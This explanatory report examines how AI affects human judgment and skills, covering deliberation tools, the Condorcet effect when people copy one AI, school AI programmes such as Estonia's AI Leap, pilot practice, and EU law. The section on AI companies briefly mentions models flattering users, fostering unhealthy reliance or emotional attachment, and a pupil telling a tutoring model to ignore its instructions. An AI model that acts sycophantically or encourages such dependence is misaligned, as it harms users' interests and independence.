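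In groups that disagreed, the minority made up 29 per cent of members on average. An analysis of the statements' meaning found that minority opinions carried a weight of 29 per cent in the first drafts and 36 per cent in the revised ones. The machine therefore did not suppress minority opinions, though people's own views still shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

Larger groups are harder to represent. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had models summarise 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. Every model represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. The Habermas Machine's designers acknowledge that seeking approval from a very large group might produce short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common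 ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters.

This process could still lose a minority's objection. Suppose the plan is to lay cobbles in the town square, and each table includes one wheelchair user who objects. If a statement includes a lone objection only one time in ten, about ten tables will report it, or roughly one in each cluster. Only about one cluster will pass it on, and the final statement will probably omit an objection that 100 people made. The designers point out that residents could inspect the statements at every level, but somebody would have to do so to find where the objection disappeared.

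People might also exaggerate their objections to move the statement closer to their own views, a risk the designers accept. Even a fair statement achieves little if nobody acts on it, and Weinberg (2026) argues that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern AI-supported deliberation. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, reject the premise that technology can fix democracy's problems.

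### When everyone asks the same AI

Large groups can judge well partly because their members make different mistakes. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60 per cent of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The majority is right if at least 51 people are, and the probability of this is

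∑ C(101, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(101 − *k*), for *k* from 51 to 101,

which is about 98 per cent. The Marquis de Condorcet published the theorem behind this result in 1785.

Now suppose that all 101 people copy one AI that is right 90 per cent of the time. Each of them has become a much better judge, but the majority is now right only 90 per cent of the time, so the group makes five times as many mistakes. Most of the damage occurs well before everyone copies the AI:

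| People who copy the AI | People who judge independently | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 98% |
| 10 | 91 | 98% |
| 20 | 81 | 93% |
| 30 | 71 | 90% |
| 101 | 0 | 90% |

If the AI is wrong and 30 people copy it, at least 51 of the other 71 must be right for the majority to be right, which happens about 3 per cent of the time.

In practice, people's errors are never fully independent, since many people read the same newspapers. An AI that was right 99 per cent of the time would be more accurate than the independent majority, so copying it would improve the result. And the theorem applies only to questions with a right answer, such as whether a closed road would delay ambulances.

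Discussion makes people's errors less independent, but it lets them share what they know. Having everyone write down a view before they hear from others or an AI, as the Habermas Machine does, preserves some of the original variety. Without this step, people may mistake repetition for confirmation. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) describes the tendency to treat related sources as if they were independent. Someone who hears the same argument from six neighbours may find it more convincing each time, without knowing that all six got it from one chatbot.

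Experiments on writing suggest that AI can make people's ideas more alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with these ideas higher on average, but those stories were more similar to each other. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found that argumentative essays also became less varied when people wrote them with a model trained on human feedback. People's own words were as varied as before, so the similarity came from the model's text.

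The effect is not universal. Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues asked people to think of unusual uses for everyday objects and found that showing them many AI ideas made the whole collection of ideas more diverse. Professional Go players also tried more new moves after superhuman programs appeared. None of this research measured political opinions, which people form over years and from many sources.

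The virtual assembly raises the same problem. About 40 groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them opinion tended to shift in one direction. The arguments on that side could have been stronger, but the groups weren't independent. They all had the same mediator, which could also have influenced the shifts. Giving different groups mediators built on different models would help separate the two explanations.

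## What schools, professions and AI developers would have to change

Citizens' assemblies give a small number of people practice at weighing evidence together. Most people do far more of their thinking at school, at work or on a phone, where a teacher, employer or software company strongly influences how much of it AI does. Each would have to accept slower or more expensive work now so that people have abilities they may need years later.

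### What pupils learn before they use AI

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, recommends in its *Digital Education Outlook 2026* that pupils develop independent thinking and basic skills first without generative AI, then with AI tools made for education, and finally with general-purpose chatbots. It cites studies in which, as in the Turkish trial, a general-purpose chatbot improved students' work but not their exam results without it. The education researcher Tammets similarly argues in *Start with the teachers* (Research in Estonia, 2025) that pupils who lack strong thinking skills may only be able to copy an AI's answers.

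This order makes more sense applied by skill than by age. A 16-year-old who writes well may be a beginner in statistics, so she could ask a chatbot to criticise her essay while working out standard deviations by hand. A school might let her use AI to summarise articles once she can summarise a short one herself and notice what a bad summary has left out. The rule shouldn't be absolute, because beginners often learn well from worked solutions, which an AI can supply.

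This would mainly require more of teachers' time, since they would have to judge when each pupil is ready. Schools also can't control what happens at home. In a survey of 5,000 European pupils aged 13 to 19, 79 per cent had used AI for homework, but only 47 per cent said they had received guidance on how to use it. The figures come from an OpenAI report on education, which *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026) summarises in Korean.

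### Examinations without AI

Homework marks no longer show reliably what a pupil can do alone. Hindustan Times' *What AI is doing to how children learn* describes a study that followed more than 26,000 pupils in a Chinese county from 2022 to 2025. Their homework scores rose by 18 per cent and they spent 45 minutes on homework instead of 64, but their monthly test scores fell by about 20 per cent within six months. The study was not an experiment, so it can't establish that AI caused the fall, but a school that looked only at homework marks would have thought its pupils were improving.

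One response is to stop grading homework. Martin Filippov, a mathematics teacher in Tallinn, bases grades only on paper tests taken in class, according to ERR Novaator's *Õpetaja*, so pupils gain no marks by having AI do their homework. The University of Sydney has gone further by dividing assessments into supervised ones, which check what students can do under controlled conditions, and others in which they may use AI. This separates what students can do alone from what they can do with AI, but it doesn't by itself make them learn more.

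Supervised exams need rooms and staff, and a two-hour exam can't test whether someone can choose a question and pursue it for three weeks. A teacher could ask pupils about their projects instead, but ten minutes with each of 150 pupils takes 25 hours. Questioning a random fifth of them on each project would take five hours, and every pupil would still have a reason to understand what they handed in, since any of them could be picked.

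### Teaching pupils when to rely on AI

Adorni (2025), in *Cyber Humanism in Education*, compares the main international frameworks describing what an AI-literate person should know. DigComp 3.0, from the European Commission, treats AI as part of general digital competence. UNESCO has one framework for teachers and another for pupils, which covers basic concepts, uses, ethics and effects on society. AILit, from the OECD and the European Commission, covers using AI, managing its risks and helping design it. Adorni objects that the frameworks give little guidance on classroom practice and rarely give learners a say in how AI systems work.

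A pupil could know a lot about how language models work and still not know whether to accept a particular answer. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where researchers agreed that competence includes knowing when to trust, challenge or override an AI. The researchers thought people learn this by practising where mistakes do little harm, and only if they are motivated to use what they learn.

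A history teacher could give pupils 20 answers from an AI, 15 right and five wrong, and have them accept or reject each one before checking it. Suppose Amira accepts 14 of the right answers (93 per cent) and three of the wrong ones (60 per cent). Her selective reliance is the difference, 33 points, and she can try to raise it next month. Learning the correct answer after each decision should help, as it did for the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

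The exercise could also make pupils too suspicious. When an AI is very accurate, even a few needless corrections can outweigh the useful ones, by the break-even rule. The teacher should therefore spend most of the lesson on how to check an answer, and tell pupils that the AI they use at home makes fewer errors than the one in the exercise.

PISA provides some evidence on lessons of this kind. In 2025 it asked pupils how often they used AI to help them learn and whether their lessons had required them to judge the quality of AI-generated information. The Hindustan Times article gives their average science scores:

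| Use of AI to help them learn | Lessons included judging AI output | Lessons did not |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 493 | 497 |
| Once or twice a year | 476 | 484 |
| Weekly | 506 | 501 |
| Almost every day | 501 | 487 |

Among pupils who use AI daily, those who remember being taught to check it scored higher than those who don't, by about two-thirds of a school year. Among pupils who never used AI, scores were slightly lower where the lessons took place. This makes it less likely that the difference arises because good schools teach these lessons more often, but doesn't rule it out. The figures also depend on pupils' memories, and daily users who remember the lessons may be more attentive than those who don't. A trial that randomly assigned the lessons could settle the question, but nobody has yet run one.

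### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia has tried to change tools, teaching and evaluation together. Its national programme, AI Leap, is named after Tiger Leap, which put computers into Estonian schools in the 1990s. The pilot year covered all 154 upper secondary schools, with about 20,000 pupils and 4,900 teachers. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, the year's budget was €4 million, half from the education ministry and half from private partners. That is about €200 per pupil, including teacher support.

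Teachers got AI accounts and began working in study groups in autumn 2025, several months before pupils got an app called ITI. The app uses OpenAI's technology but has different instructions from ordinary ChatGPT. If a pupil requests an essay on Greek gods, it first asks what the essay is for and whether the pupil is short of time. Educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for its behaviour, including whether it prompts pupils to find their own mistakes and explain their reasoning. The developers test the app against these criteria and adjust it when it doesn't meet them.

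Many pupils have not taken to the app. Visak, who runs the programme, reports in *Enne pärisaru ja siis tehisaru* that about 12,500 pupils opened accounts, but only 4,000 to 5,700 used the app each month in spring 2026. Visak says their most common complaint was that it asked too many questions. Satisfaction averaged 3.07 out of 5, though only 182 pupils gave a rating, according to the Korean summary of OpenAI's report. The roughly 900 pupils who tested the app before its national release liked being questioned, perhaps because those who agree to test a learning app are unusually keen to learn.

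In November 2026, about 3,200 pupils were using ITI each week, roughly one in six of those with a licence. ERR News' *€2 million tender seeks developer of schools AI learning platform* adds that pupils preferred ordinary ChatGPT because it answered faster. Jaan Aru, who leads the study of the programme's effects, says in Kuulutaja's *TI-Hüppe esimene õppeaasta* that step-by-step guidance supports learning better but that pupils may not prefer it. A good tool may therefore help little if pupils can get a quicker answer elsewhere and their grades don't depend on what they can do alone.

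Nobody yet knows whether the app improves learning. Aru's group at the University of Tartu is studying more than 9,000 pupils, with first findings due at the end of 2026. The study includes a randomised trial, standardised tests and measures of persistence, so it should be much more informative than figures on use. OpenAI is a partner in the study and the app is built on its model, which is a reason for the other researchers to control the analysis and publication. OpenAI warns in its education report that the number of accounts, use and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and it advises governments to require independent evaluations that suppliers cannot refuse.

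In an independent assessment commissioned by AI Leap, the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics identifies 12 risks, including unreliable assessment, more work for teachers and price rises by suppliers. Sutrop argues in *AI Leap requires technological courage and educational wisdom* that teachers still can't see enough of how their pupils learn with the app. But the new contract will bar teachers from reading pupils' conversations, which is reasonable because pupils may hide their confusion if they know a teacher is watching. Pupils could instead choose one exchange each week to show the teacher and explain what they learned from it.

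### How airlines keep pilots flying

Employers have a stronger reason than schools to let AI do the work, because customers pay for the result. But aviation has long required people to practise a task that a machine usually does. US airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and they train and take checks in simulators. In January 2013, after finding an increase in manual flying errors, the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. Since 2019, US airlines have also had to train pilots in manual flying for situations such as unreliable airspeed readings.

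The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 is an example of this danger. Ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew lost control of an aircraft they could have kept flying, and all 228 people on board died.

Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in 2014. The pilots could still control the aircraft and read the instruments fairly well, even though many said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who practise only the physical handling of the aircraft could therefore neglect the skills most at risk.

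Rules on practice are also hard to enforce. The US Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in 2016 that the FAA was not in a good position to determine how often airline pilots flew manually. Airlines also changed many other things in the same years, so the accident record can't show how much these rules helped.

Other professions can copy parts of this system more cheaply. Daniel, the imaginary claims assessor, could decide 30 old claims a month without AI and compare his decisions with the known outcomes. At ten minutes each, this would take five hours, about 3 per cent of his working time, and his mistakes would not affect any customers. Doctors who read breast scans for the British screening programme already assess sets of 60 difficult cases in the PERFORMS scheme. Such tests can reveal a decline in skill that would be hard to see in daily work with AI.

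### A hypothetical hospital rota

Practice is harder to arrange when it involves real patients. Suppose ten doctors at a hospital do 4,000 bowel examinations a year, or 16 each working day, with an AI that marks suspicious growths. With the AI, they miss an important growth in 20 of every 1,000 examinations. Without it, they miss one in 30 of every 1,000 if they have kept in practice and in 50 if they have not.

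The hospital considers a rota under which doctors do some examinations without AI. This causes ten extra misses per 1,000 of those examinations. It also keeps the doctors in practice, which prevents 20 misses per 1,000 examinations done while the AI is out of service. The rota therefore prevents more misses than it causes only if doctors do more than half as many examinations during outages as the rota schedules without AI.

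| Share scheduled without AI | Examinations a year | Extra misses a year | Days without a working AI needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 2 | 6 |
| 10% | 400 | 4 | 12.5 |
| 20% | 800 | 8 | 25 |

At 10 per cent, each doctor does 40 unaided examinations a year, a little less than one a week. Four patients a year have a growth missed so that future patients will be safer. If the AI fails on only two days a year, the rota does more harm than good. As the AI becomes more accurate, patients lose more by being examined without it, and as it becomes more reliable, doctors need their unaided skill less often. Both changes would weaken the case for a rota, unless the skill also helped doctors notice the AI's mistakes.

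To reduce the harm from examinations without AI, the hospital could have the doctor examine each section of bowel alone and then see the AI's marks before moving on. If this caught three-quarters of the extra misses, a 10 per cent rota would cause one extra miss a year instead of four and would break even after about three days of breakdowns. Two extra minutes per examination would add up to about 13 hours of doctors' time a year. But doctors who know that the AI will check their work may concentrate less, so they might keep less of their skill.

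The figures also assume that doctors lose skill when they use AI and that these shares are enough to prevent it. The colonoscopy studies leave both points uncertain, so the hospital should start with a test, for example by showing each doctor 60 recorded clips that contain a growth. A doctor who normally spots 80 per cent would usually score between 70 and 90, so a single test would miss a modest decline in one person. The average for all ten doctors would be accurate to within about three points. If that average held steady from year to year, the hospital would have no good reason to begin a rota.

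If it did begin one, it should tell patients and let them refuse. Teaching hospitals face a similar choice when they let trainees operate under supervision, which puts some current patients at slightly greater risk so that future patients will have surgeons. Choosing only low-risk patients would limit the harm, but the doctors would get less practice on difficult cases.

### What AI companies promise

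Anthropic and OpenAI publish rules for how their models should behave. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model not to flatter people or encourage reliance that is against their real interests. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but Claude should respond differently to someone who has said they want to improve. Anthropic also asks Claude to encourage independent thinking and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions.

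OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, forbids sycophancy and requires models to help users without pursuing an agenda of their own. In October 2025 the company added a rule against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the AI. The Model Spec covers that kind of dependence in much more detail than users' loss of skills. Its first version, from May 2024, did include the example of a mathematics tutor whose developer had told it not to give away answers, which the model was supposed to obey even if the pupil told it to ignore its instructions. So a school can impose a tutoring rule, but someone using an ordinary chatbot at home mostly gets what they ask for.

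Anthropic's test resembles Frankfurt's idea of wanting to have a desire, and it is a sensible standard. But the model has to guess what each user would think on reflection, usually from a few lines of text. This will be hardest with people who have stopped reflecting on how they use AI, since they provide little evidence of what they would think.

The companies measure some of this. Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* looked for signs of disempowerment in real conversations. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It judged that its updated model behaved as intended 97 per cent of the time on a set of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, up from 50 per cent for the previous model. Outside the companies, Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues built HumanAgencyBench (2025), which scores models on six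 behaviours, including encouraging learning and leaving important decisions to the user. They found low to moderate support for users' agency overall, with large differences between models.

All three examine conversations, and none tests what users can do alone after months with the AI. A company could find out quite cheaply by randomly giving consenting users either the ordinary chatbot or one that asks for their own attempt first, then testing everyone without AI three months later. Detecting a difference as small as a tenth of a standard deviation would take about 1,570 people in each group. If each test cost $30, the total would be under $100,000, plus the cost of recruiting extra people to replace dropouts.

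### Why a company might neglect users' own ability

Suppose a company has 1,000 subscribers who each pay £15 a month. A new default setting would build skills eventually worth £10 a month to each of them, but it is slower, so 100 of them leave for a rival. The company loses £1,500 a month, while the 900 who stay eventually gain £9,000 a month. The company could charge for that gain if subscribers could see it, but people notice a delay immediately and may never notice a skill they kept. A company that puts revenue first will therefore leave the setting off.

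The way an AI company charges affects its incentive to tutor. A tutoring exchange may take six messages where a direct answer takes one, so a company that charges per message earns more from tutoring at first, but loses revenue later if the pupil needs help less often. A company that sells flat-rate subscriptions has a short-term incentive to give direct answers, because each extra message costs it money. It also wants people to renew, and a person who can work well without the AI can cancel more easily.

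Developers also have incentives to keep their users skilled. Skilled users may find more valuable things to do with an AI, as experienced programmers often do, and a company with a reputation for weakening its users could lose schools and employers as customers. These large buyers can also ask for qualities that individual users can't easily judge. Estonia did this with its 19 criteria, and its next contract, worth up to €2 million, will run for 18 months. For the initial 30,000 accounts, that is at most about €3.70 per account per month. A government could make part of such a payment depend on independent tests of what pupils can do without the app.

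### Positive Alignment

In a May 2026 paper, Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, propose a broader aim for AI developers. They argue that most alignment work tries to prevent harm. They call this negative alignment and consider it necessary, but a model could pass all its safety tests and still be of little help to anyone trying to live well. Positive alignment would also have AI actively support human and ecological flourishing, while remaining safe and leaving people to decide what flourishing means for them.

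The paper compares this change to the rise of positive psychology, which studies well-being as well as mental illness. It suggests that a model with a positive aim might avoid faults such as sycophancy, which developers would otherwise have to fix one by one. This is a hypothesis, and the comparison is weak evidence for it, because a method that helps a person through depression may not work on a language model.

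To avoid paternalism, Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish consented guidance, in which a user authorises an AI to help them act in line with their longer-term goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. Suppose Nadia is learning Spanish and tells her AI in January to make her attempt every translation first. When the AI does this in March, it is carrying out her own decision. If the AI's developer had chosen this for her because learning languages is good for people, it would be imposing its idea of a good life, even if Nadia learned just as much.

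Consent is less clear in practice. In April Nadia is at a clinic in Madrid with a sick child and needs a translation at once. The AI should provide it, so the arrangement needs an exception for emergencies. If she asks for an exception every evening because she is tired, the AI has to decide, like Lang's adviser, whether she is tempted or has changed her mind. It could ask her once, on a quiet day, whether she wants to keep the rule, and follow her answer. Many people never change their settings, so a company should also explain its default plainly when someone first uses the product and make that default easy to change.

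The paper's second safeguard is to have many legitimate centres of oversight, so that no single company or government decides what counts as flourishing. This would make it harder for one mistaken idea of the good life to spread everywhere. Communities could adapt models to their own values. For example, a nurses' union and a religious school could set up the same model differently. The mechanisms the paper lists are public constitutions, audits, ways of settling disputes and markets for software that sits between a model and its users.

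However, letting people choose how to use AI can also defeat the purpose. Estonian pupils could already choose between an app that made them think and one that gave them the answer, and many chose the answer. Adults may make that choice for themselves in private matters, but schools and licensing bodies have stronger grounds for requiring people to be able to work without AI. They can test this ability and let people decide how to use AI the rest of the time.

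### What European law requires

Since February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has required organisations that supply or use AI to take measures towards AI literacy among their staff. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The European Parliament voted 569 to 45 for a position that kept an obligation on AI providers, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

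The duty survived in a weaker form. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates the amending regulation to 8 July and its publication to 24 July. Under the new Article 4, suppliers and organisations that use AI must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that they do not have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level. An employer could therefore comply by offering a reasonable course, without testing whether it made anyone better at rejecting wrong answers. The duty covers only staff and others who act for the organisation, not pupils or customers.

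The other duty is human oversight of high-risk AI, which includes some systems for marking exams and choosing job applicants. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use them to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The 2026 amendments postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws.

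These articles come closer than Article 4 to protecting reflective capacity, but they do not explicitly require overseers to practise or take tests without AI. A teacher who approved AI-generated exam marks for five years might lose the ability to mark an essay and still have the right training certificate. Regulators could deal with this before the rules apply by accepting regular unaided tests as evidence of competence, which would also give employers a reason to pay for them.

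### Who would get good help

All these changes could widen the gap between rich and poor. OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports that, in PISA, disadvantaged pupils were less likely to have lessons in judging AI output. Pupils who used AI daily for learning scored slightly higher in science than pupils who never used it (493 to 489), but the apparent benefit came from their family background. When the OECD compared pupils from similar homes, the daily users scored lower (494 to 499).

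Keeping AI out of lessons would not remove this inequality, because wealthier pupils would still have parents or tutors to show them how to use it well at home. Pupils without that help may gain the most from a good AI tutor and lose the most from an ordinary chatbot. A public tutoring app costs a few euros a month, far less than a human tutor. The Digital Education Outlook also recommends that governments provide devices, internet connections and teacher training, which can cost more than the software, and offer alternatives for pupils who still lack access.

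Teachers' time is likely to be the scarcest resource. Viberg and colleagues warn that pressure to cut costs may lead institutions to automate decisions fully, but they also note that automation could free time for people to do other things. In a survey of Estonian teachers, 723 estimated that AI saved them an average of 1.8 hours a week. In that time, a teacher could ask ten pupils to explain their work without a screen, spending ten minutes with each. A school short of money could instead employ fewer teachers.
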